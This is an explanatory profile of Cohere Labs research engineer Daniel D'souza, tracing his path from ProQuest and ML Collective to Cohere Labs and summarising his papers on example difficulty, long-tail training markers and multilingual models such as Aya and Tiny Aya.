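# Daniel D'souza: research on training data, evaluation and multilingual models at Cohere Labs

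## Who is Daniel D'souza, and how did they come to Cohere Labs?

Daniel D'souza is a research engineer at Cohere Labs, the non-profit research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere. They study the data that AI models learn from, especially its rare and difficult parts, as well as multilingual models and the public rankings that compare models. D'souza was working as a data scientist in Michigan when their first papers came out in 2021. They then contributed to the lab's projects as a member of its open community, and had joined its staff by August 2024.

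The job title comes from *Thank You for Joining Connect 2025!*, Cohere Labs' page collecting the talks from its 2025 conference. D'souza had the same affiliation in September 2026, as the fourth of eight authors on *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small model that reasons in its user's language. There is no record of a later change of role.

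A Cohere Labs job posting for a research engineer asked for people who write reliable code that others can extend, run ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed), and turn researchers' ideas into working implementations. The posting accepted industry experience in place of a master's degree. Engineering and research seem to overlap at the lab, since D'souza has been first or joint first author of two papers since joining the staff.

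### Training examples, fine-tuning and the long tail

The AI models D'souza studies are large networks of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a model on examples, such as a photograph labelled "horse" or a question with a good answer, rather than writing its rules by hand. After each batch of examples, the training program measures how far the model's output is from the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, compares this procedure, called gradient descent, to a blindfolded hiker who looks for the lowest point of a valley by feeling for the slope and taking small steps.

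Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training. Developers take a trained model and continue training it on a chosen set of examples, usually thousands or tens of thousands, to fit it to a purpose. Chatbots depend on instruction fine-tuning, in which each example pairs a request with a suitable response. One example request in *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) is to write a recipe from a list of ingredients.

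A model trains mostly on whatever is common in its data. In a large dataset, a few kinds of example are very common and a great many are rare, and the rare kinds together make up the long tail. Languages follow this pattern. People speak more than 7,000 of them, yet 73% of the popular datasets for instruction fine-tuning are primarily English, according to Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*. The long tail also includes unusual photographs, unusual programming tasks and requests that few users make.

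D'souza has returned to the problem of rare data throughout their career. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish between rare examples that a model can still learn and examples with wrong labels. In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to train language models to do better on rare requests.

### ProQuest and ML Collective

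D'souza signed the 2021 paper with two affiliations, ML Collective and ProQuest, D'souza's employer, which sells research databases to libraries. The paper gives a University of Michigan e-mail address for correspondence with D'souza, which suggests some tie to the university but does not establish that D'souza studied or earned a degree there. D'souza's undated profile on the code-sharing site GitHub still describes them as a data scientist at ProQuest in Ann Arbor, Michigan, who loves working on problems in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. D'souza's later affiliations show that the profile is out of date.

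Cohere For AI, as Cohere Labs was then called, described ML Collective as a non-profit that offers research training to anyone through open collaboration and mentorship. The description appeared in a notice for a community talk by ML Collective's co-founder, Rosanne Liu, who also worked at Google Brain at the time. A group like this can give someone with an industry job and no research post collaborators and an affiliation to publish under. The 2021 paper had four authors: D'souza and Zach Nussbaum of ML Collective, Chirag Agarwal of Harvard, and Sara Hooker of Google Research's Brain team. D'souza and Hooker were the corresponding authors, and the group presented the work at a workshop of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

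D'souza joined projects that other people led for two other early papers. In 2021 they were fourth of 61 authors on MasakhaNER, a dataset paper on African languages. In 2020, Agarwal and Hooker had circulated a two-author paper on a method for scoring the difficulty of training examples. When it appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2022, D'souza was the second of three authors.

### Cohere For AI and its open community

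Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019, and the company sells language models to businesses and governments. Hooker joined in 2022 to lead its research lab, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*. In *Exploring the unknown, together*, Cohere Labs says its purpose is to do fundamental research and create more points of entry into the field. The lab has a paid staff, and it pursues the second aim through a community that anyone can join online.

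The community's most unusual offer to its members is an affiliation to publish under. In *Community Researchers*, Cohere Labs invites every member to publish as "Cohere Labs Community" and gives the title of Community Researcher to those who list no other affiliation. Members find one another on the chat service Discord, where one channel is for loose ideas and another is for people who have a plan and need collaborators. The lab suggests that they write down the project's scope, try out prospective teammates on small contributions and then meet weekly. It also gives some projects free access to Cohere's models.

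The Maya project, for example, began in April 2024, when Nahid Alam proposed a version of the lab's multilingual Aya model that could also interpret images. Two other members joined Alam in leading the work, and the group published a model, a dataset and later two workshop papers. Some members also take charge of a subject. *ai safety cohere labs* (2024) is by the community's lead for AI safety and alignment, who has held that role since January 2024 and has organised more than a dozen talks by researchers in the field.

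D'souza was publishing as a community member by March 2023. That month, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) reported in *FAIR-Ensemble* that averaging the predictions of several near-identical models helps most on the groups on which a single model performs worst. D'souza and Wei-Yin Ko were joint first authors, and both gave their affiliation as "Cohere For AI Community", while Hooker's was the lab itself. By then the community had started Aya, a project to build a dataset and a language model for 101 languages, with an introductory call in January 2023. When the two Aya papers came out in February 2024, D'souza was listed as a community member on both, third of 33 authors on the dataset paper and fifth of 17 on the model paper.

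Cohere Labs was called Cohere For AI until 2025, and was a non-profit arm of Cohere under both names. SiliconANGLE's *Cohere announces Aya Expanse multilingual AI model family for researchers* (2024) used the old name in October 2024, and the lab's staff signed the technical report *Aya Expanse* (2024) under it that December. By July 2025, the newsletter came from Cohere Labs (2025). Later accounts often apply the new name to earlier years, so D'souza now appears among the "Cohere Labs" community researchers for papers they signed under the old name.

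### Joining the staff

The only evidence for D'souza's move is that the word "Community" was dropped from their affiliation. In August 2024, *Multilingual Arbitrage* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2024) proposed drawing training data from several models, according to which is best in each language. D'souza, again a joint first author, signed it as "Cohere For AI", which places the move between February and August 2024. The later limit is firmer, because researchers often sign with the affiliation they held while they did the work, and the Aya project had run for about a year before its papers appeared. D'souza may therefore have joined somewhat before February.

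Others took this route too. Ko signed as a community member in 2023 and as a Cohere employee in February 2024. Shivalika Singh, the first author of the Aya dataset paper, was still in the community that month, but by the 2025 conference she had the same title as D'souza, Research Engineer at Cohere Labs. So the community was a way into the company, at least for people who took leading parts in its research. Those people were few compared with the 2,997 who registered on Aya's platform to write and correct text in their own languages.

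### Sara Hooker and the other co-authors

Hooker has been D'souza's most frequent collaborator. As of February 2026, the page *Daniel D'souza* on dblp, the main computer science bibliography, listed twelve separate works, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Hooker is the last author on ten of them, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the senior researcher who guided the work. The collaboration began while Hooker was at Google and D'souza was at ProQuest. It continued when Hooker ran Cohere For AI and D'souza was a community member, and then inside the lab. It is a fair guess that this acquaintance drew D'souza to the community, though affiliations alone cannot prove it.

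D'souza's and Hooker's research interests also overlapped. In *Sara Hooker*, a biography for the TWIML AI podcast, Hooker described the work at Google as training models that not only score well on a test set but are also "interpretable, compact, fair and robust". D'souza's papers with Hooker from 2021 to 2023 are about the examples and groups that an average score hides.

Julia Kreutzer, a senior research scientist at the lab, co-wrote six of the twelve works. The first was MasakhaNER in 2021, so this connection also predates D'souza's time at Cohere. Ahmet Üstün, the first author of the Aya model paper, and Marzieh Fadaee each share five works with D'souza, all from 2024 or later. Ko shares four. Ammar Khairi, a more recent collaborator, led two 2025 papers on which D'souza was second author. Both are about getting better answers from a multilingual model by having it produce several, then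 choosing among them or combining them.

Hooker announced in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving, and stayed through September to oversee applications to the lab's programme for junior researchers. Hooker then founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, who had been Cohere's senior director of inference (the running of finished models). The company wants to build models that keep adapting to their tasks without costly retraining, and Kahn reported in February 2026 that it had raised $50 million. Cohere promoted Fadaee to head of Cohere Labs.

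D'souza stayed at Cohere Labs. In October 2025 they published a paper with Khairi, Fadaee and Kreutzer, which was D'souza's first without Hooker since MasakhaNER. The September 2026 reasoning paper lists Fadaee and Kreutzer as principal senior advisors at the end of the author list, where Hooker's name used to appear.

### Talks and posts

D'souza has said little in public outside their papers, and only about the same research. At the 2025 conference they gave a talk on the long tail, "Cracking the Long Tail: Real-Time Control for Underrepresented Task". *Treasure Hunt* covers the same subject, and the lab's July 2025 newsletter names D'souza first among the five people who led that work. In their slides on the paper for NeurIPS 2025, another of the field's main conferences, the five ask whether a change in training could make a model both easier to steer and better at uncommon tasks. They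 contrast this with prompt engineering, the practice of rewording a request until the model responds well. D'souza also co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of the ranking site Chatbot Arena, which Singh and Yiyang (Oliver) Nan presented at the 2025 conference where D'souza spoke.

D'souza's profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, has one article, "A Deepdive into Aya Expanse", about the family of multilingual models that the lab released in October 2024. D'souza was third author of the technical report on those models. The profile also has two models with the lab's old initials, C4AI, in their names. There are no known interviews, talks or posts by D'souza on AI risk or AI governance.

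## What makes a training example hard, and how can models do better on rare ones?

A model can fail on an example because the example is unusual or because its label is wrong. Developers need to know which, since more data of the same kind helps only when the example is unusual.

### The variance-of-gradients score

Developers can't check a million photographs by hand, so they want a score that ranks the most difficult ones first. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) proposed one that needs only a few copies of the model saved during training, in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*. D'souza joined after Agarwal and Hooker's first version. The later version credits Agarwal and D'souza as equal contributors but does not list their individual contributions.

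The score measures how much each pixel's influence on the model's answer changes during training. Suppose the image shows a horse. The model computes a raw score for each class, then converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the raw horse score with respect to one pixel is the rate at which that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter while the model's weights stayed fixed. Late in training, these gradients have mostly settled for easy images but keep shifting for hard ones.

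Let K be the number of saved copies, or checkpoints, and N the number of pixels. Sₜᵢ is the gradient at pixel i in checkpoint t, averaged over the colour channels, and μᵢ is the mean of that gradient over all checkpoints. The score for the image is then

VoG = (1/N) Σᵢ √[ (1/K) Σₜ (Sₜᵢ − μᵢ)² ]

A pixel whose gradient is 0.4 at all three checkpoints adds nothing to the total. A pixel with gradients of 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6 has the same mean but a spread of about 0.51. The paper prints the root sign over 1/K alone, which is probably a mistake. With the root over the whole sum, the spread is a standard deviation, although the method's name refers to variance. The last step subtracts the average score of the image's class and divides by that class's standard deviation, so that a horse photograph is compared only with other horse photographs.

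The main test was whether models misclassify high-scoring images more often. Agarwal and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 60,000 small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on the much larger ImageNet. The networks misclassified 10.4%, 33.1% and 23.3% of the test images, respectively. The team then sorted the test images into ten groups by score. On all three datasets, the error rate rose with the score and was highest in the top tenth, though they only plot this trend and don't list the error rate for each group. Low-scoring images tend to have plain backgrounds with the object in the middle, while high-scoring ones tend to have clutter, odd angles or extreme close-ups.

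In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of 20% of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised every label, including the wrong ones. On CIFAR-10 the mean score was 0.85 for the shuffled images and 0.62 for the rest, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.82 and 0.54. With 50,000 images, these differences are far larger than chance would explain, but they are only about 0.4 and 0.5 of a standard deviation. The two groups therefore overlap heavily, and the score alone could not reliably identify wrong labels.

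The method's best feature is that it needs little compute. The last three checkpoints are enough for a stable ranking, whereas a rival measure, the C-score, can take up to 20,000 training runs per dataset. The choice of checkpoints matters, though, because in the first three epochs (passes through the training data) the pattern reverses and high-scoring images have the lower error rate. The team also tried using the score to detect corrupted handwritten digits. It came third of ten methods, behind two that require training an extra model.

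### Telling rare examples from wrong ones

Odd-angle photographs and wrong labels both get high scores, so a developer cannot tell from a high score what to do with an example. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, with D'souza as first author, addresses this problem by separating atypical examples, which are correctly labelled but unusual, from noisy ones, which have a wrong label or a corrupted input. A horse in a rare pose is atypical, and a model can learn to recognise it from more pictures like it, so the sensible remedy is to collect more such examples or give them more weight in training. More pictures of horses labelled "donkey" would not help, so noisy examples like these need relabelling or removal.

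To give the model more to learn from, the team used data augmentation, training it on randomly flipped and cropped versions of images, and watched which difficult examples improved. An example is probably atypical if the model's probability for its given label rises, but the label may be wrong if that probability stays low.

To test the idea, they needed data in which they already knew which images were noisy, atypical or typical. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 so that 20% of the images were noisy, with shuffled labels, 20% were atypical and 60% were typical. In one version, called the frequency dataset, the atypical images were chosen at random and appeared once each, while every typical image appeared twice. In the other, the atypical images were the 20% with the lowest C-scores, meaning they were the least consistent with the rest of the data.

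They then compared training with no augmentation, with standard augmentation of every image, and with targeted augmentation. The targeted method augmented every image for the first three epochs. From the fourth epoch, it augmented only the 20% of images whose labels had the lowest probability under the model, re-ranking the images each epoch.

Without augmentation, the model gave the atypical and noisy images similarly low probabilities, and the overlap grew as training went on. Standard augmentation separated the two groups until the model began to memorise the wrong labels near the end. Targeted augmentation kept them separate throughout. The evidence for this, the paper's main result, is a set of plots. D'souza and colleagues did not report how many noisy images a developer would catch this way, or how many atypical ones the developer would throw out by mistake.

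They did report accuracy on the test set, and there targeting helped on only one of the two image collections.

| Training set | No augmentation | Standard | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency | 60.7% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency | 36.7% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10, C-score | 72.1% | 77.0% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, C-score | 42.7% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

On CIFAR-10, targeting beat standard augmentation by 15.4 points on the frequency dataset and 8.4 on the C-score dataset. On CIFAR-100, it did worse by 5.5 and 4.0 points, respectively. The paper doesn't explain the difference. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, so its typical images may also need the extra variation, but nobody tested that. Targeting may therefore be a good way to diagnose data even if it isn't the best training method.

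The rarity and the noise were also artificial. The atypical images in the frequency dataset were ordinary pictures that the model saw half as often as the others, which is only mildly rare. The noisy labels were shuffled at random, whereas people confuse similar things, such as donkeys and horses, and those mistakes may be harder to detect.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem a year later in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They split a training set into two halves, trained a model on the first half until it got every example right, and then continued training on the second half alone. They scored each example in the first half by the epoch after which the model never classified it correctly again.

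Models forgot the wrong labels first. The second half of the data contains many correctly labelled horses, and training on them soon makes the model forget that a single horse was labelled "donkey". A rare example has little in common with anything in the second half, so the model forgets it slowly. With film reviews, one of the first sentences the model forgot was "Lacks depth", which had a positive label.

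Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the examples wrong labels and measured how well this forgetting time identifies those examples. Their score was the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one, so guessing would give 0.5. Forgetting time scored 0.938 on CIFAR-10, and 0.958 when combined with how late the model first learned each example. On CIFAR-100, forgetting time alone scored 0.865, lower than the 0.899 for a simpler measure, the number of epochs in which the model classified the example correctly during the first round of training. The combination scored higher than both, at 0.926.

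Learning time separates rare examples from common ones much better than forgetting time, which hardly separates them. So a developer needs both measures to do what D'souza and colleagues wanted to do. The method also depends on how large the training steps are in the second round, because very small steps let a large model learn the new half without forgetting the old one. Even so, the 2022 paper is stronger evidence that a model's behaviour in training can separate bad labels from rare examples, since its error rates can be compared with those of other methods.

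### Averaging identical models

In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues improved accuracy on rare examples by averaging the predictions of 20 copies of the same network, trained on the same data with only the random choices in each training run differing. On a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, average accuracy rose from 92.02% to 94.04%, while accuracy on men, very few of whom are blond in that dataset, rose from 9.44% to 21.80%. The copies' predictions differ most on the classes that a single model handles worst, so averaging changes more answers there. Average accuracy levels off after four or five copies, but accuracy on the worst classes keeps rising well beyond that. Still, 21.80% is very poor accuracy on a yes-or-no question, and a developer has to train and run every copy.

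### Treasure Hunt: adding markers to the training data

Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that scale has improved average performance, but failures on rare knowledge persist. Prompt engineering is an unreliable fix because small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects. In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, as first author, and four colleagues addressed the problem during training rather than relying on users to refine their prompts.

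Treasure Hunt attaches a list of markers to each training example. An answer about physics in French would carry the markers "Sciences" for its domain and "French" for its language. Researchers in machine translation had long used similar tags, usually for one property at a time, such as the politeness of a sentence. Treasure Hunt has 90 markers in 13 categories. Four categories describe length: the number of tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), the number of sentences, the number of paragraphs, and a label of concise, medium or long. Two describe quality, as a score and as a quartile within the example's language. The others cover task, domain, programming language, output format, style, human language, and whether the text came from a person, a translation or another model.

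D'souza and colleagues took the markers from what they already knew about each dataset where they could. They used software to count lengths and got many of the quality scores from a reward model, a separate model that Cohere uses to rate answers. When the domain, task or format was missing, they had Cohere's Command R+ model classify the examples using definitions.

The markers appear twice in a training example, once after the user's request and again at the start of the answer. The model therefore learns to write out the markers first and then an answer that fits them. If x is the request, y the answer and m the full list of markers, training minimises

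−(1/|D|) Σ log p(y, m | dropout(m), x)

over all the examples in the dataset D. In words, the model has to predict the answer and the complete list of markers from the request and an incomplete list. The word "dropout" stands for random deletion. For half of the examples, the team deleted every marker from the request, and for the rest they deleted a random half of them. They never deleted markers from the answer.

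Deleting markers matters because most users will never type one. When the team left some markers in every request, the model learned to rely on them, and without them it named the right domain only 3.3% of the time and the right language 1.2%. With the standard amount of deletion, it got the domain right 74.9% of the time, the task 53.6%, the format 47.4% and the language 99.2%. In use, the model reads an ordinary request, predicts the markers, writes them out and answers accordingly. Users and developers can set any marker by hand for more control.

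### What the markers changed

The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 2.7 million examples with markers in 23 languages, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the same examples without markers. This is a fair test of whether markers help, but it cannot show whether they beat simpler remedies, such as repeating the rare examples more often, because the team did not try any. The marked model also learned from extra information, since Command R+ and the reward model had judged its training data.

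Length gives the clearest result. One test request asks for famous actors who started out on Broadway, in 199 words or less. The baseline broke the limit in 36.58% of such requests. The marked model, given the same text and inferring its own markers, broke it in 24.74%. In the last setting, the team deleted the length instruction and set the token-count marker to 199. Violations fell to 1.25%. This is the 35.3-point improvement over the baseline that the paper's abstract reports.

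Most of that gain requires somebody to set the marker. With identical requests, the improvement is 11.8 points. The marker also counts punctuation, so an answer of 199 tokens usually has fewer than 199 words, which makes the limit easier to keep. The user doesn't have to set the marker, though. When the team had another Cohere model, Command A, read each request and add the markers, violations fell to 0.75%.

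The paper measures general quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to another model's answer to the same request. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, the requests were difficult ones from Chatbot Arena users, and the opponent was Google's Gemma2-9B. The baseline won 32.1% of the comparisons. The marked model, inferring its own markers, won 37.8%, a gain of 5.7 points, but it still lost to Gemma more often than it won.

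The gain was larger, at 9.1 points, in domains that each made up less than 5% of the training data, such as law, medicine and finance. This is the most direct evidence that markers help with the long tail, but the paper gives 5.7 points as both the overall gain and the gain in the common domains alone. If the rare domains gained more, the two figures cannot both be exact unless those domains make up very little of the test. D'souza and colleagues included the 5.7-point gain in the NeurIPS abstract but omitted the 9.1-point gain.

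The programming results do not depend on a judge, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Code made up 27.2% of the training data, and about three quarters of that was writing new code. Repairing faulty code and translating between programming languages were rare. Success at the first attempt rose by up to 14.1% on repair, 6.5% on translation and 3.2% on writing new code. These gains are relative, so a 14.1% gain would take a model from repairing 30 programs in 100 to about 34. The rarest tasks gained the most here too, which makes the long-tail claim more believable than the win rates alone would.

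Another experiment tested whether the quality markers could be used to adjust the quality of the model's answers. Moving them from the lowest setting to the highest raised the win rate against the baseline from 48.21% to 56.5%. The same reward model that had scored the training data judged the answers, so the result shows that the model trained with the markers learned the reward model's preferences. The team collected no human ratings, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers.

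The paper has no section on limitations, but it does report some drawbacks and weak results. It warns that too much deletion could stop the model from learning how markers relate to answers, though deleting all the markers from 70% of requests worked about as well as deleting them from 50%. Markers can also interfere with each other. Adding the domain to the length marker raised the win rate on the length test from 21.22% to 24.72%, but also raised violations from 1.25% to 1.87%. In translation from English, the gains were statistically significant in only 5 of 22 languages. Markers were more effective at keeping the model in the language the user asked for. Across 14 languages, the average share of answers entirely in the right language rose from 68.6% to 79.6%, but in Turkish it fell from 84.7% to 78.6%.

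## What did D'souza's multilingual projects build and find?

In most languages, developers have too few examples to train a chatbot, let alone to choose between hard and easy ones. Singh and colleagues compared the main sets of instruction data available in early 2024. Alpaca, with 52,000 examples, was entirely in English. The data for Meta's Llama 2 covered 27 languages but was 90% English, and xP3, a set of 81 million examples built to be multilingual, was still 39% English. Models also break text in neglected languages into more tokens, so speakers of those languages pay more and wait longer.

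D'souza's first large multilingual project, MasakhaNER, addressed a shortage of African-language data for named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Adelani, Abbott and colleagues (2021) built the first large, high-quality public dataset for this task in ten African languages, then tested how well existing methods performed on it. MasakhaNER covers a single skill, whereas the Aya project tried to collect examples of the many skills a chatbot needs.

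### The Aya Dataset and the Aya Collection

The Cohere For AI community asked fluent speakers to use the Aya website to write original requests and answers in their own language, correct existing examples, and rate other people's contributions. An original example earned two points on a public leaderboard. A correction earned up to three, one each for rating the example, editing the request and editing the answer. The organisers made the site work on phones, which 46% of users chose, and added a Google login after finding that few people in some countries used Discord.

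The team had planned to include the 101 languages covered by Google's older model mT5. Some of these attracted too few contributions to include. Speakers of Wolof, a West African language not on the list, contributed so much that the team added it. The finished Aya Dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages, and only about 2% of it is English.

It also reflects who volunteered. More than two thirds of registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68.1% identified as male. Asia accounted for 58.8% of contributions and Africa for 27.4%, while less than 14% came from the rest of the world, including Europe and Latin America. Singh and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including how much time people could spare and their beliefs about sharing data, but did not establish which mattered.

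The Aya Collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages, most of which come from templates and machine translation. A template is a short text with gaps that turns an existing dataset into requests and answers. For example, a film review labelled "positive" can become a request to judge the review's tone, with "positive" as the answer. Fluent speakers wrote the templates, and the team applied them to 44 datasets. The team also translated 19 datasets, some into as many as 101 languages.

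The Collection includes the Dataset, but the speakers' own examples make up only about 0.04% of the total. In *Aya*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) inferred from the launch announcement's figure of 513 million that most of the examples were probably generated automatically. Handwritten examples are scarce, while templated examples are repetitive and translated ones keep the cultural assumptions of the English original.

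### The Aya Model of 2024

Üstün and colleagues used both resources, together with older data, to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter version of mT5. Their mix had 203 million examples in 101 languages, 51 of them lower-resource, and was 21.5% English. Few of the examples were handwritten, but 56.2% of those were in lower-resource languages, compared with 5.2% of the Aya templated examples. The templated share was probably so low because templates need existing datasets, and lower-resource languages have hardly any. The team left Wolof out of training because mT5 did not cover it.

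The team also filtered older data. At least two people inspected every template in an extended version of xP3, and a third settled disagreements. They removed 50.2% of the English templates and 35.9% of the multilingual ones for faults such as empty answers, bad grammar or near-duplication.

The Aya Model beat mT0 and BLOOMZ, two earlier open models, on most tasks while covering more than twice as many languages as either. It also beat mT0x, a variant of mT0 fine-tuned on the same 101 languages, so language coverage can't explain the difference between those two models. Aya's scores were 13.1% higher in relative terms on tasks with a fixed set of answers and 11.7% higher on tasks that require writing. Aya had a 75% win rate when human judges compared the two models' answers in seven languages. Separate safety training cut harmful answers to adversarial requests by 78–89%, according to human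 experts.

These results are now dated, because the underlying mT5 is from 2020 and Cohere Labs has since built newer multilingual models on other base models. But the lab was still using the Aya Collection dataset to train a model in 2026.

Both Aya papers name more than one first author. D'souza is listed near the front of both, which suggests he contributed substantially, though author order doesn't show what he did.

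### Choosing among teachers and among answers

When people cannot write enough examples, developers often train a smaller model on a strong model's answers to a set of prompts. The smaller model picks up the biases of the strong model, called the teacher, and training on a single source can also lead to model collapse, in which a model's output becomes narrower and worse. The risk is greater with many languages because no teacher is best in all of them. A teacher that writes excellent French may write poor Yoruba, which the smaller model will also learn.

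Multilingual arbitrage, on which D'souza was a joint first author, uses these differences by sending each prompt to the model in a pool that is likely to answer it best, rather than sending every prompt to one teacher. The French prompts might go to one model and the Yoruba prompts to another, and the smaller model trains on the combined answers. In the ACL 2025 version of the paper, the method is called "multilingual arbitration".

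Odumakinde and colleagues found that this clearly beat training on a single teacher's answers. Their models reached win rates of up to 80% against models such as Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral v0.3, and improved most in lower-resource languages. Cohere For AI then used arbitrage to produce training data for Aya Expanse.

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same request. In *When Life Gives You Samples* (2025), Ammar Khairi, D'souza and colleagues studied how to draw several answers from a multilingual model and select the best one. This improves the output without retraining, but it takes several times the computation for each request, and the selection method has to identify good answers in every language.

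*Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (2025), by Khairi, D'souza and others, introduces Fusion-of-N, a method that merges candidate answers instead of selecting one and losing whatever was good in the others. For example, one answer may have the right facts in clumsy Swahili, while another reads well but has a mistake. A model called the fusor compares all the candidates and writes a new answer from their strongest parts. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues cite this work in *Tiny Aya* (2026) for the finding that fusion consistently gives better answers and adapts to differences between languages and tasks. They used Fusion-of-N to make training data for their own model, with Gemma 3, Command A and DeepSeek-V3 as teachers and Command A as the fusor.

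### Tiny Aya

Cohere launched Tiny Aya, a set of models covering 70 languages, at the India AI Summit in February 2026. D'souza was third of 26 authors on the technical report. The models have 3.35 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the 2024 Aya Model. Gülen (2026) reports in *Cohere launches Tiny Aya multilingual AI models for 70+ languages* that they can run on everyday devices without an internet connection. Tiny Aya Global is for general use, and three variants favour the languages of particular regions: Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific.

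Salamanca and colleagues tried to treat languages more evenly from the start, beginning with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built mostly from English text will split Khmer or Telugu into many tiny pieces. To prevent this, the team gave each language i the weight

wᵢ = dᵢbᵢ / Σₙ dₙbₙ

in the tokenizer's training text. Here d depends on how much data the language has, and b on the group of languages that share its family and script. A language's share therefore does not depend on its amount of data alone. The resulting tokenizer needs fewer tokens than those of similar models for Khmer, Telugu, Gujarati and the Ge'ez script used for Amharic.

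For fine-tuning, the team translated data into languages that lacked it, then rewrote some of the prompts to sound more natural or to refer to local life. It trained separate models on data for groups of regions and merged each with the global model by combining their weights. This was meant to keep the regional gains without losing the global model's more consistent behaviour and safety.

The table compares Tiny Aya Global with three models of similar size. The figure in brackets is the standard deviation across languages, so a smaller one means more even performance.

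| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 86.9 (6.2) | 77.6 (24.9) | 67.3 (30.2) | 81.1 (18.3) |
| Hard requests | 67.4 (6.1) | 65.8 (23.2) | 70.1 (28.5) | 76.7 (15.5) |
| School maths | 52.8 (11.7) | 55.4 (26.5) | 60.9 (33.6) | 62.5 (26.7) |
| Translation | 43.5 (14.0) | 38.9 (20.0) | 30.5 (19.5) | 36.1 (19.4) |

Tiny Aya is the best of the four at everyday requests and translation, and the most even on all four tests. It is the weakest at maths on average, but not in African languages, where it solved 39.2% of problems, compared with 17.6% for Gemma3-4B and 6.25% for Qwen3-4B. It also scored lower than Gemma and both Qwen models on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-4B a few weeks after Tiny Aya, and it beats Tiny Aya by a wide margin on hard requests.

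The scores for the two kinds of request come from GPT-4.1, which rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency. Salamanca and colleagues chose these ratings over win rates because early versions of Tiny Aya had won more than 90% of Welsh comparisons with Gemma3-4B simply by answering in Welsh, however bad the answer was. Those wins raised the average but didn't measure how good the model's Welsh was. The same objection applies to the win rates in the lab's earlier multilingual papers, including the 80% for arbitrage, particularly since the largest gains there were in lower-resource languages.

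### Reasoning in the user's own language

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in English, even when the question is in another language. Someone who doesn't read English then can't check the reasoning, and the meaning of the question may change when the model translates it. Mofakhami and colleagues, with D'souza as fourth author, trained a version of Tiny Aya called L2-Thinker to reason in the language of the question.

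The obvious way to do this is to translate English reasoning into every language. But a single chain of reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so translation is expensive, and one mistranslated step can ruin the logic. The team therefore used a small amount of translated reasoning and combined it with two kinds of data that are easier to get:

- About 2.2 million examples of reasoning in English, mostly on maths, science and general problems.
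- Translated reasoning in 44 other languages, with at most about 5,000 examples for most of them. Arabic, French, German, Japanese and Korean had more.
- About 4.9 million ordinary requests and answers in 67 languages, with the reasoning left blank.

The team mixed all three in every training batch. It also removed English examples that would translate badly, such as those that included exact word counts or discussed translation.

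The examples without reasoning mattered a great deal. In one experiment, the team trained the model on translated reasoning in ten languages and tested it on school maths in other languages. Without these ordinary examples, the model reasoned in the right language 46% of the time and solved 49% of the problems. When they made up 10% of the mix, those figures rose to 89% and 67%. By learning to answer in the user's language, the model apparently learned to reason in it too. The best share was 20–30%, because at around 40% the model began to skip the reasoning.

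Adding languages also helped. As the team increased the number of reasoning languages besides English from one to two and then ten, the rate for unseen languages rose from 14% to 35% and then 60% on school maths, but only from 10% to 16% on a test of following instructions. Accuracy in the languages already covered stayed about the same, so there was no sign that the added languages took up model capacity that the others needed.

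The finished model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time on each of six tests, which together covered 60 languages. The training data had no translated reasoning for some of these languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. In the 15 languages with the least web text, the rate was 94.5%.

To measure how this affects accuracy, the team trained a second version of the model on the same data, but with all the reasoning in English. On five of the six tests, L2-Thinker's accuracy in languages other than English was at most 2–3 points lower than that version's. On the sixth, an advanced maths test called PolyMath, L2-Thinker scored 11.1% and the English-reasoning version scored 18.6%. Mofakhami and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for most uses. But L2-Thinker gave about 40% fewer correct answers on the hardest problems, where people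 most need a reasoning model.

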